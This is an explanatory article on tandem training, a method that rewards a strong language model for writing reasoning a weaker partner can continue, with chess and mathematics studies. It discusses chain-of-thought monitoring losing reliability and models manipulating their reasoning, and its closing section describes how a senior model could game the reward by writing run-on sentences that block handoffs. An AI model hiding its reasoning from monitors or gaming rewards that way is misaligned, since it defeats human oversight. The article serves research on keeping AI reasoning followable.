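# Tandem training: teaching language models to reason in ways a weaker partner can follow

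## Why might people stop being able to follow a capable model's reasoning?

Tandem training teaches a language model to work in a way that a weaker partner can follow. The model being trained, called the senior, writes each solution together with a second model, the junior, whose weights stay fixed. Control of the text passes between them at random, and the senior is rewarded only when the joint solution is correct. This encourages the senior to write steps that the junior can continue from. Researchers first tried the idea in chess in 2024. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) applied it to text, and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to competition mathematics.

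Tandem training responds to a worry that the way developers now teach models to reason may make that reasoning hard for people to follow. A grade-school problem is enough to explain the worry.

### How a model learns to reason

Julie buys lettuce for a salad. She spends 8 dollars on green lettuce and 6 dollars on red, and both kinds cost 2 dollars a pound. How many pounds does she buy? (The problem comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,792 such word problems that West and colleagues used for their experiments.)

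A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model processes the question and the text so far, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This random selection is called sampling. After "she spent 8 + 6 =", for example, the model might give nearly all of the probability to "14" and a little to "16". Because each token is sampled, the same model can answer the same question twice and be right only once.

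A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. In Julie's case, it might be "The lettuce cost 14 dollars in all, and 14 / 2 = 7." This text can help the model reach the answer, because each token becomes input for the next one. Once the model has written 14, it can divide that by 2.

Reinforcement learning makes good chains of thought more likely. The model attempts a problem from start to finish, and each attempt, called a rollout, gets a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of high-scoring rollouts become more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program supplies the score. For Julie's problem, the program extracts the last number and compares it with 7. The older alternative is a second model that has learned to imitate human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026),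 a book on this stage of training, argues for using a program wherever one will do, because it takes little compute, returns the same score every time, and can't be swayed by flattery. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a correct solution in an unexpected format can score zero.

Now take four rollouts on Julie's problem, made up for illustration.

| Rollout | Reward |
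|---|---|
| The lettuce cost 8 + 6 = 14 dollars. At 2 dollars a pound, that is 7 pounds. Answer: 7 | 1 |
| 8/2 + 6/2. Answer: 7 | 1 |
| g4 r3 ~ tot. Answer: 7 | 1 |
| The lettuce cost 8 + 6 = 16 dollars. At 2 dollars a pound, that is 8 pounds. Answer: 8 | 0 |

A widely used RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets a value of about +0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. The full sentence and the scrap "g4 r3 ~ tot" get the same value, because nothing in the calculation depends on how hard a rollout is to read.

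Indifference to readability doesn't by itself push a model towards unreadable reasoning. A model starts out fairly readable because it learned from text that people wrote. One reason it might move away from that is that RLVR strengthens any habit that raises accuracy, whether or not a person could follow it. Jiao and colleagues cite token-level analyses that trace part of the gain from RLVR to the positions where the trained model departs furthest from the model it started as. They also cite Jose's study of illegible chains of thought to suggest that some of the strangeness is tied to the capability. GRPO penalizes drift from a reference model, but it penalizes useful and useless departures alike. Answer-only training can therefore let reasoning become unreadable, but finding out how often this happens, and how badly, takes observation.

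### Two cases on record

An early and well-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained it from a base model and skipped the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked solutions. They sampled 16 outputs for each question and rewarded a correct final answer and a layout that separated the thinking from the answer, but they did not constrain the thinking itself. The model solved 77.9% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination with one attempt each, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

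Guo and colleagues attribute the language mixing to a base model trained mostly on Chinese and English text, and to the lack of a reward for staying in one language. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for language consistency and began training with a small set of reasoning traces that annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational style. The case shows that a model that was strong for its day, when rewarded for its answers, could reach accurate ones through reasoning that was hard to read. It doesn't show that the model developed a private code, because English and Chinese are both human languages and a bilingual reader would have an advantage in following the reasoning.

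The more recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it. In one set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and the testers can read them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of these notes. One reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving mechanisms of two colours. Another, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", pairs operations with the screen coordinates of the controls that perform them. ARC Prize calls this an "on-the-fly algebraic shorthand" and reports similar behaviour in other models, though their notes are less precise and less dense.

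The shorthand is weak evidence that illegibility is tied to capability, though Jiao and colleagues cite it as an example. ARC Prize's staff could explain every line they printed, with the game replay beside it. Nobody compared Astra's play with and without the shorthand, so we don't know whether it helps. The notes are also only what the model kept, and may not resemble how it reasoned. In a second set-up, the software preserved Astra's reasoning state between turns in a form that ARC Prize could not inspect. The best score there was 99.9%, against 62.7% with the visible notes alone.

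### What OpenAI's chief scientist is worried about

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* (2026) three days after Astra's release began. In the essay, he describes large training runs as experiments whose results become harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable. OpenAI's main method for monitoring its models has been to read their chain of thought. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning text itself, on the theory that a model then has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", referring to Astra's generation of models.

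His reasons are that reasoning now runs together with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, many of which OpenAI does have to supervise; that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning; and that they can do more without writing any reasoning down. All three problems would remain even if the chain of thought were in flawless English. Jiao and colleagues quote the phrase "alien mind" to argue for more followable reasoning, but the concern behind that phrase is wider than the one their method addresses.

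People still have reasons to want to follow a model's reasoning, and some have little to do with misconduct. West and colleagues mention doctors who must make the final decision on a treatment plan a model proposes, and judges who must rule on a case a model argues. Jiao and colleagues add the driver of a partly automated car, which may drive better than the person but still be unsafe if the person can't anticipate what it will do. They also want people to be able to learn from a capable model and not only delegate to it.

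### Five things that "followable" can mean

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using one word for several properties. Each property below depends on the reader, which may be a person or another model.

- Text is predictable when the reader can guess what comes next: "Let me work through this step by step" surprises no one, and tells no one anything about lettuce.
- Text is continuable when the reader can take over partway and still finish correctly: given "the lettuce cost 14 dollars in all", a weaker model can divide by 2.
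- Text is checkable when the reader can tell whether it is right: someone who would never have found the factors of 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97.
- Text is readable when a person can make sense of it: a solution that switches between English and Chinese fails this for a reader who has only English, even if a bilingual model could finish it without trouble.
- Text is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer: a model that has memorised "7" and then writes out a tidy division has produced a readable, checkable and unfaithful solution.

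Tandem training directly trains continuability. The reward depends only on whether the text the junior and senior write together reaches a correct answer. Any improvement in the other properties is a side effect and has to be measured separately. Jiao and colleagues measure predictability, which they call junior legibility. Checkability has its own training method, the prover–verifier game, in which a model learns to write solutions that a designated verifier can check.

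Readability and faithfulness are the easiest pair to confuse, because a fluent explanation feels sincere. Guo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a conversational, first-person manner, but warned that it might win "unwarranted trust from users" because it mostly reflected their own engineering.

Experiments suggest that answer-only rewards do not reliably produce some of these properties. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and ran two tests before and after training. First, they cut off the chain of thought after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full chain. If the cuts made no difference, the model had settled on its answer before it began reasoning. Second, they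 deleted the answer from the chain and gave the rest to a stronger model, once with the question and once without. If the stronger model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning was sufficient on its own.

In a model of 3 billion parameters, the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had climbed by more than 50 points. On a matrix puzzle, for instance, accuracy could improve while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model could solve many of these puzzles without reasoning in words, and on the tasks with the lowest scores, training without a chain of thought did about as well. This limits how far the result generalizes, because a model may be less able to solve hard competition mathematics without written reasoning. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for the two measures,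 which the original reward had left out, both improved and accuracy held up.

### Intelligible means that a partner can take over

West and colleagues doubt that rewarding a written definition of readable reasoning would achieve much, because any definition fixed in advance would have to suit different readers, settings and times, and a model could learn to game it. They propose a practical test instead. A partial solution is intelligible to another agent if that agent could continue it for at least a few steps without making it fail.

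The paper's example is a proof that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n+1)/2. A well-trained model might start by defining the generating function A(x) = x + 2x² + 3x³ + …, which stores the sequence 1, 2, 3, … in its coefficients. This start works because the series equals x/(1 − x)², and dividing by another (1 − x) turns each coefficient into a running total. The coefficient of xⁿ in the result, x/(1 − x)³, is n(n+1)/2. But someone who has never met generating functions would not know how to continue the proof after that first line.

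The other opening is "By induction", followed by a check that the formula gives 1 when n = 1. A good school student can take over from here. Suppose the formula holds for n. Adding the next number gives n(n+1)/2 + (n+1), which is (n+1)(n+2)/2, the formula for n+1. A program that scored only the finished proofs would rate the two openings equally, but randomly handing off to the student would favor this one, because the student can continue from it.

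The test separates the two openings for that student, but both would pass if the partner were a specialist in combinatorics. An opening can also pass without being understood, since a student who can't follow the first line might ignore it and start again by induction. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a pair may succeed because the junior understood what the senior wrote, but also because the two divided the work, one corrected the other's errors, or each reasoned partly alone.

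## How did the idea begin, in chess?

The takeover test comes from chess, where one player hands another a board position instead of a half-finished proof. Chess programs, or engines, now play far better than any person, and commentators call a move that only a computer would choose an "engine move". People who copy such a move into their own games often can't follow it up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong engine could learn to play moves that a much weaker player could carry on from. Theirs is the only tandem study in which the senior learns to make moves rather than write text.

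### Two engines and two games

The strong player in the study is Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before Leela moves, a search uses both to explore how the game might go. Hamade and colleagues ran a small version with a limited search. They estimate its rating at about 3050, which is still superhuman.

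The weak player is Maia. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* explains that Maia is a customized version of Leela, trained on human games to choose the move a person would play, even when a better one exists. Most of the experiments use Maia 1100, which was trained on games between players rated 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile there. It chooses moves without searching ahead. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% against them, so the gap between Leela and Maia 1100 is enormous, even though their ratings come from different scales.

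In both of the study's games, two teams play each other, each with a strong engine as senior and a Maia as junior. The senior is Leela on one team and the engine under test on the other.

In Stochastic Tag Team, a fair coin decides before every move whether the senior or the junior plays it, and the two can't confer. Suppose Leela gives up a knight for an attack that works only if its side then finds five exact moves. Leela has a 1 in 32 chance of playing all five. Otherwise Maia has to find at least one of them, and if it misses, the attack fails and the team is a knight down.

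In Hand and Brain, a variant that people also play, the senior is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. Maia is the hand and decides which knight to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often chooses a worse move because it suits his partner better.

### Three ways to build a better partner

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of senior for these games. The simplest, called tree, adds search to Maia's own network and uses no strong engine. The search concentrates on continuations that are likely under Maia's move probabilities, so tree's moves reflect how its partner tends to play.

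The expector does the calculation explicitly. In Tag Team, it takes five candidate moves and looks two plies ahead for each, a ply being one move by one side. (Jiao and colleagues later compared a single step of a language model's reasoning to a ply.) The first ply is the opponents' reply and the second is its own team's next move. Two coin tosses decide who plays them, which gives four equally likely cases. The expector plays out each case with models of the other three players, and a shallow Leela search estimates the chance of winning, w, at the end. It then chooses the move m with the highest average:

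¼ × [w(m, SS) + w(m, SJ) + w(m, JS) + w(m, JJ)]

The first letter in each pair shows whether the opposing senior or junior replies, and the second shows whether the expector or its own junior moves next. In an invented example, an attacking move gives an 80% chance of winning if the expector moves next but 40% if Maia does. A quiet move gives 66% and 62%. An engine built to play every move itself would attack, but the expector plays the quiet move because the quiet move averages 64% and the attack 60%. In Hand and Brain, the expector names the piece with the best average result over the moves Maia might make with it.

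Tandem training developed directly from the attuned agent, the only one of the three agents that needs training. Hamade and colleagues generated 10,000 team games in which Leela and Maia played against another Leela and Maia, and trained a network on them, starting from Leela's weights. This training made the network's estimates of who would win account for the chance that Maia might take over, and shifted its move probabilities towards the moves the teams had played. They call this "tandem training with the targeted skill" in their closing discussion. The later language-model method works in broadly the same way, but the current version of the senior keeps producing new joint solutions as it learns, whereas the attuned agent learned from one batch of games that the original Leela had played.

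### Winning together and losing alone

The results are win shares. A win share is the number of wins plus half the draws, divided by the number of games, so 50% means the sides are level. In Tag Team, a lucky run of coin tosses can decide a game, so Hamade and colleagues used the same set of toss sequences for every senior and played each sequence twice, with the teams swapping colors.

| Senior | Tag Team, against Leela's team | Hand and Brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
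|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The last column gives the Tag Team versions. The attuned agent for Hand and Brain did worse alone, at 4.5%. The expector for that game can't play alone because it only names pieces.

The attuned agent took only 12.5% of the points against Leela alone, but 55% when each of them had a Maia for a partner, so it didn't win by being the better chess player. The tosses favored neither side and the partners were identical, so its advantage must come from how its moves affected the two Maias. The contrast is starker for Tree, which hardly ever took a point from Leela alone but still beat Leela's team in both games.

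Being weaker than Leela is not enough to make a senior a better partner. Maia, in the bottom row, is the weakest senior available and the most similar to its partner, yet it lost heavily in both games.

The gains are modest for two of the three seniors. By the usual rating formula, a 55% share corresponds to an advantage of about 35 rating points, and the expector's 66.5% to about 120. The attuned agent's score when playing alone implies that it had become roughly 340 rating points weaker than Leela. The small gain seems repeatable. Hamade and colleagues trained the Tag Team version eight times, and the runs scored between 53.5% and 56.0%, each give or take one percentage point.

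Hamade and colleagues also tried leaving Maia's moves out of the training, thinking that copying a weak player's moves would weaken the engine. The version that learned only from Leela's moves was indeed stronger, scoring 36.5% against Leela alone, but it was a worse partner, scoring 52% in Tag Team even though it had 40,000 games to learn from. They suspect that learning Maia's moves lets the engine's search anticipate its partner, much as tree's search does.

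### How the seniors won

To find out where the advantage came from, Hamade and colleagues measured the loss of each move, the number of percentage points by which it lowers the team's chance of winning, as Leela estimates it. In Tag Team, the attuned agent's moves lost 1.43 points on average and Leela's lost 1.17, but the attuned agent's Maia lost 3.77 points a move and Leela's Maia lost 4.19. The attuned agent therefore lost 0.26 points a move more than Leela, while its junior lost 0.42 less than Leela's junior. The expector did better on both counts, losing 0.21 more than Leela while its junior lost 0.84 less than Leela's. For all three seniors, the gap between the juniors was widest when the team was already winning, because a weak player's mistakes can lower the chance of winning most when that chance is high.

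The two Maias are the same program, so the seniors must have made the game easier for one of them or harder for the other. Hamade and colleagues looked for three effects:

- Tricking: the senior's move makes the opposing junior's very next move worse.
- Helping: the senior's move makes its own junior's next move better, once the opponents have replied.
- Indirect effects: the senior's earlier choices lead to positions, perhaps many moves later, in which its own junior does better than the opposing one.

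They could not compare the two juniors directly, because the winning and losing teams face different positions. To measure tricking, they compared the opposing Maia's loss just after the senior had moved with its loss just after the senior's own Maia had moved. They measured helping in a similar way, two plies later, and split the results by which opponent had replied in between. To measure indirect effects, they compared the juniors only on moves where neither senior had played either of the two previous plies. Leela's own figure from the same games is in brackets.

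| Effect, in percentage points | Tree | Expector | Attuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking | 0.54 (−0.03) | 1.38 (−0.27) | 0.25 (−0.01) |
| Helping, after the opposing Maia replies | 0.36 (0.26) | 0.61 (0.30) | 0.21 (0.34) |
| Helping, after Leela replies | 0.46 (0.15) | 1.88 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Indirect | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

The expector looks exactly two plies ahead and, as expected, relies on short-range effects. Most of the attuned agent's advantage seems to be indirect, since the juniors differed by 0.37 points even on moves that no senior had just set up. The attuned agent tricked the opposing Maia a little, but it helped its own Maia no more than Leela helped its Maia partner.

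A second analysis supports the same conclusion. Hamade and colleagues had Leela and the attuned agent move in the same positions, then measured how much Maia lost with its reply. In positions that Leela's team had met, Maia lost 3.87 points after Leela's move and 3.95 after the attuned agent's. In positions that the attuned agent's team had met, it lost 4.33 and 4.46. Switching between Leela and the attuned agent changed Maia's loss by about 0.1 points, while switching between the two sets of positions changed it by about 0.5. So the attuned agent mostly seems to have learned to reach positions where a weak opponent makes mistakes, though some of the difference may reflect that its team was ahead more often.

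Hamade and colleagues also built separate expectors for tricking and helping, and tricking scored higher. One expector looked a single ply ahead, so it could only trick the opposing junior, and it scored 62.5%. The other assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' reply, so it could only help its own junior, and it scored 57.0%. Helping is harder because an opponent moves before the junior does.

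Tree was the best senior in Hand and Brain, scoring 60%, but it made its partner, Maia, play worse. Maia's moves lost 0.22 points more than the moves it would have chosen without a brain. Only the expector improved its partner's play, by 0.30 points. Tree's advantage appeared when it named a different piece from the one Maia would have moved and Maia then played the move tree had chosen. Opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move after such a correction, compared with 3.8 after one of Leela's.

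All this weakens the chess study as evidence for what people now want from tandem training. West and colleagues kept the names senior and junior and the random handoffs, but a word problem has no opposing team to trick. The helping-only expector shows that an engine can beat Leela's team purely by making things easier for its partner, but it had a model of its partner and calculated what would help. The attuned agent learned from joint games, as later seniors learn from joint solutions, and it won without making its partner's next move any easier than Leela did.

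### Unfamiliar partners

In the tests so far, each senior played with the Maia its builders had designed it for. Hamade and colleagues also tried pairing seniors with other juniors, starting with Maia 1900, the strongest version available to them.

Hamade and colleagues built new seniors for Maia 1900 and then swapped the juniors. The seniors built for Maia 1900 all still beat Leela's team when paired with Maia 1100, by 1 to 7 points. The seniors built for Maia 1100 often lost when paired with Maia 1900. The tree dropped to 41.5% in Tag Team, and the attuned agent dropped to 37.5% in Hand and Brain, though the expector and the attuned agent kept a small lead in Tag Team, with 53.0% and 51.5%. The researchers guess that seniors built for weak juniors take more risks to exploit them. A trap that catches a beginner may just be a bad move against someone who spots it. A senior built for better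 players sets fewer traps, and it loses little by this when the players are weaker.

Hamade and colleagues then tested only the expector, partnering it with 23 models, each tuned to imitate a different Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. They gave it the general-purpose Maia closest to the player's rating, so it had only an approximation of its partner. Its median win share was 53.3%. After 3,000 games with each model, it had a statistically significant lead with 18 of them, and the other five results were inconclusive.

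That result is encouraging, because a system that works with people will rarely have an exact model of each one. But it is well below the 66.5% that the expector scored with an exact model of the junior. An earlier test on a single player, rated 1650, also showed a lower score with a less exact model. The expector scored 57% with the general-purpose Maia 1900 as its guide and 68% with a model of that player, each give or take two points. These partners were still imitations, and no human played in any of the experiments.

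For the hardest test, Hamade and colleagues kept the junior's skill the same but changed its style. They limited the search of Stockfish, a more traditional engine, until it played about as well as Maia 1100, though it still chose very different moves. With this junior, the expector and the attuned agent built for Maia both lost to Leela's team, scoring 44.0% each. Seniors built for the weak Stockfish also lost when they played with Maia, with the expector scoring 43.5% and the attuned agent 48.5%. With the weak Stockfish as the junior, the expector built for it scored 55.0%, but the attuned agent trained for it scored only 51.0%, which Hamade and colleagues don't count as a success.

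The seniors had adapted to Maia's particular mistakes, and a win turned into a loss when Maia was replaced by an equally skilled partner that made different ones. A language model that trains with one frozen junior could adapt just as narrowly, so its results with that junior can't replace a test with another.

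## How does tandem training work on a language model?

Chess is divided into moves, so a coin flip can determine who plays each one. A language model writes a solution token by token, often with several tokens to a word, and the text has no ready-made equivalent of a move. Having two models write one solution therefore requires choosing the points where control can switch between them.

In both studies of tandem training on text, control can switch between the two models at each new word. West and colleagues tried this first, with a simple training algorithm. Jiao and colleagues then combined it with GRPO and called their version TRLVR.

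### Two models, one solution

The two versions have the same basic procedure:

1. Both models read the question and the solution so far.
2. Each model samples a next token on its own.
3. The software adds the token from the model in control and throws the other one away.
4. Whenever a new word begins, a fair coin decides which model has control.
5. The models repeat these steps until the one in control ends the text, or the text reaches a length limit.
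6. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives the whole text a single reward, 1 or 0.
7. The training algorithm updates the senior's weights and leaves the junior's alone.

Both models process every token, including those the other wrote, so either can take over at any point. They can't communicate outside the text, and nothing in the text marks which model wrote which token. The senior continues from the junior's tokens exactly as it would from its own.

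The models share the solution but can have different prompts. In some of West and colleagues' experiments, the senior read the question in English and the junior read it in German. The models do need the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, because each token that one model writes becomes input for both. Different families of models number their tokens differently. West and colleagues think this restriction would be straightforward to remove, but so far each study has paired models from a single family, Llama 2 in theirs and Qwen3 in the later one.

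Here is a tandem rollout on Julie's salad problem, with invented coin tosses. S stands for the senior and J for the junior. For simplicity, each number or symbol counts as a word, and each word as one token.

| Word | The | lettuce | cost | 8 | + | 6 | = | 14 | dollars. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | S | S | J | J | S | J | J | S | J |

| Word | So | 14 | / | 2 | = | 7 | pounds. | Answer: | 7 |
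|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | J | S | S | J | S | J | S | S | J |

The answer is right, so the reward is 1. The senior worked out the total and began the division, but the junior chose what to divide by and wrote the result. The junior also wrote the final 7, which is the only thing the program checks. A senior could reason perfectly up to that point and still get no reward if the junior wrote the wrong number.

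The two versions differ slightly in when they toss the coin. Suppose the senior is in control, has just written "The", and proposes the token "lett" as the start of "lettuce". Because this token would begin a new word, West and colleagues' software tosses the coin before adding it. If the junior wins, its own proposal, perhaps "total", is added instead. TRLVR adds "lett" first, then tosses the coin to decide which model writes the next token, so the junior may have to finish a word that the senior started.

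If every word were a single token, the two orders would be equivalent, because each word would be equally likely to come from either model. They differ only for words of more than one token, which TRLVR can split between the two models. Jiao and colleagues present their schedule as following the earlier one, and the difference is probably too small to matter much.

### From one reward to an update

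Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all the tandem rollouts that the pair might write. The gradient of the expected reward is the direction in which a small change to the senior's weights would raise it fastest. Jiao and colleagues give this formula for it:

∇θ E[r(y)] = E[ r(y) × Σ ∇θ log πθ(yₜ | hₜ) ]

The sum, Σ, covers only the tokens that the senior wrote. The other symbols are as follows:

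- y is the finished text, and yₜ is the token at position t.
- r(y) is the reward for that text, 1 or 0.
- E is an average over tandem rollouts, and so over the coin tosses and both models' random choices of token.
- θ is the set of the senior's weights, and ∇θ is the gradient with respect to those weights.
- hₜ is everything that comes before position t: the question and all earlier tokens, whoever wrote them.
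- πθ(yₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the senior gives to the token yₜ after reading hₜ.

When a rollout succeeds, training changes the weights to make each of the senior's tokens more probable in the place where it appeared.

The junior's tokens drop out of the sum because training can't change the probabilities the junior gives them. Suppose a rollout has two tokens. A coin toss gives the senior control, and the senior writes a token to which it gave probability 0.6. A second toss gives the junior control, and the junior writes a token to which it gave probability 0.8. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. Its logarithm is log 0.5 + log 0.6 + log 0.5 + log 0.8. Only log 0.6 depends on the senior's weights, so the gradients of the other three terms are zero.

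The logarithm appears because the gradient of any probability P equals P times the gradient of log P. This identity turns the gradient of an average into an average of gradients, which the software can estimate by sampling rollouts.

The argument assumes that the senior affects the tosses only through the words it writes, which is true in TRLVR. Under West and colleagues' order, however, a token that the senior proposed but the software discarded can trigger a toss, so the senior's weights have a small extra influence that this formula would omit.

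In TRLVR, GRPO replaces the raw reward r(y) with the advantage, the score that compares a rollout with others on the same problem. Suppose that the pair writes eight rollouts on Julie's problem, the number that TRLVR uses, and five of them are correct. The average reward is 5/8 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. The advantages are:

- for each correct rollout, (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77
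- for each wrong rollout, (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29

Every senior token gets an advantage of +0.77 in a correct rollout and −1.29 in a wrong one. *Dr. MAS* (2026) explains that when ordinary GRPO trains several language models as a team, it applies the shared advantage to every model that contributed. Tandem training uses the advantage to update only the senior.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to unusual results. If only one of the eight rollouts had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65 and each failure's −0.38. TRLVR keeps the division, but verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a documentation page for the training software that Jiao and colleagues used, describes a setting that turns it off. In the five-of-eight group, each correct rollout would then have an advantage of +0.375 and each failure −0.625.

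With or without the division, if all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the senior learns nothing from them. This limits how weak a junior can usefully be. If the junior causes every joint attempt at a problem to fail, the senior can't learn from that problem, even if it could solve it alone.

### Blame for the junior's mistakes

A single reward for the whole text can't show whether the senior or the junior was responsible for the result. Suppose that in another rollout on the salad problem, the junior wins the toss after "8 + 6 =" and writes 16. The pair then divides 16 by 2, answers 8 and gets no reward. Although the junior made the mistake, training makes all of the senior's words in that rollout less probable, including a good "The lettuce".

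Over many rollouts, much of this unfairness averages out. "The lettuce" also appears in successful solutions, and if it doesn't affect the junior's chance of a slip, the pushes in each direction tend to cancel. But if a certain way of setting out a sum often leads the junior to write 16, it will appear more often in failures and gradually lose probability. Unlike the expector in chess, the senior doesn't need a model of its partner or a description of its weaknesses, only enough rollouts for the pattern to outweigh the noise. West and colleagues suggest that later methods could speed this up by assigning credit to the tokens or passages where handoffs go wrong.

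### What to do with the junior's words

The formula leaves out the junior's tokens, so TRLVR records which model wrote each token as the pair generates text. When it updates the senior, it multiplies the terms for the senior's tokens by one and those for the junior's by zero. This list of ones and zeros is called a mask. The junior's tokens still affect the senior, because the senior continues from them and they help determine the reward, but the update doesn't directly train the senior to write them.

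In their main experiments, West and colleagues trained the senior on the junior's words as well as its own, instead of masking the junior's. They used a variant of REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, that discarded the wrong rollouts and made every token in the correct ones more probable. Training on the rollout in the tables above would make their senior more likely to write "cost" and "dollars" where the junior had written them, as well as its own "The lettuce".

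This training pushes the senior to write like its junior in two ways. Joint solutions succeed more often when it does, and the senior is also trained directly to produce the junior's words. If the senior's jargon disappears, either effect could be responsible.

In a later set of runs, West and colleagues gave the junior's tokens a smaller weight. They also gave wrong rollouts a negative weight instead of discarding them, so that the senior could learn from failure. They chose both weights by how well the pair did together on problems held out from training, without considering jargon. In one pairing, the weights were 0.2 for the junior's tokens and −0.5 for wrong rollouts. In another, they were 0.35 and −0.3. Jiao and colleagues set the junior's weight to zero because they had no principled way to choose another value and wanted any difference from ordinary GRPO to come only from the tandem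 rollouts.

| | West and colleagues, main runs | Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per problem | 2 | 8 |
| Longest solution | 256 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Coin toss | Before a new word's first token | After a new word's first token |
| Wrong rollouts | Discarded | Negative advantage |
| Weight of the junior's tokens | 1 | 0 |

### Why a plain step can beat a better one

In the first section's example, GRPO gave the same value to a full sentence and to the fragment "g4 r3 ~ tot", because both led to 7. Tandem training changes how often each kind of step leads to a correct answer, but it doesn't add a score for readability either.

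Suppose that the senior can write its next step as "g4 r3" or as "that is 4 pounds of green and 3 of red". The shorthand suits the senior slightly better, but it often confuses the junior. These invented figures give the chance of a correct final answer, depending on who writes the next stretch of the solution:

| Step | Senior continues | Junior continues |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 0.95 | 0.30 |
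| Plain | 0.90 | 0.85 |

If the junior takes the next stretch with probability q, the chances of success are:

- jargon: 0.95(1 − q) + 0.30q
- plain: 0.90(1 − q) + 0.85q

When the senior works alone, q is 0 and the jargon step is more likely to succeed, with probability 0.95 compared with 0.90 for the plain step. The two are equally likely to succeed when q is about 0.083, or 1 in 12, and above that the plain step is better. At q = 0.5, the jargon step succeeds with probability 0.625 and the plain step with 0.875. The crossover comes at such a low q because jargon raises the probability of success by only 0.05 when the senior continues, but lowers it by 0.55 when the junior does.

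How quickly the senior changes also depends on how often it already writes plainly. Suppose it chooses only between a plain step and a jargon step, and picks the plain one with probability s. The gradient on the score that sets the balance between them is then s(1 − s) times the plain step's advantage in success rate. If the senior starts out writing plainly one time in ten, s(1 − s) is 0.09. Training it alone would push it towards jargon with a strength of 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045. Tandem training at q = 0.5 would push it towards plain writing with a strength of 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225, five times as much.

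But if the senior wrote plainly only one time in a thousand, the push toward plain writing would be about 90 times weaker. At s = 0 there would be no push, because training can only strengthen what appears in the rollouts. The junior may lead the senior to write plainly more often, even when the junior's words are masked, because a language model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, and the junior wrote about half of that text.

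In this calculation, the reward favors whatever the particular junior can continue, whether or not it is plain English. If the junior had the same training in shorthand, so that it succeeded 90% of the time after "g4 r3", jargon would earn more reward than plain English at every value of q up to 1.

For the same reason, the pressure can be weak early in training. TRLVR starts the senior and junior as identical copies of one model, so at first it makes no difference which one a toss selects. As training changes the senior, it may develop habits that the junior can't follow, and the tosses then start to penalize those habits. West and colleagues mostly began with two models that already differed in skill or language, so their seniors had something to unlearn from the start.

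Tandem training could also make the senior somewhat less capable. In the example, a senior that has learned to prefer the plain step will succeed 90% of the time when it later works alone, instead of the 95% it could have achieved. Real steps may not involve this trade-off, since a clear step can also be the one that works best for the senior.

### How a senior could keep control

The argument works only if the junior takes over. A senior that is better at mathematics than its junior can earn more reward by writing in a way the junior can follow, but also by preventing handoffs.

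If control could change only at the end of a sentence, the senior could join its steps with semicolons into one very long sentence. There would be no toss before the full stop, so the senior would solve the whole problem by itself. This could happen without planning, because rollouts in which the senior happened to write longer sentences would succeed more often. GRPO would reinforce the longer sentences, and tandem training would slowly turn back into ordinary training. The same could happen with handoffs at line breaks or paragraphs. Jiao and colleagues point out that the incentive grows during training, because a stronger senior gains more by excluding its partner.

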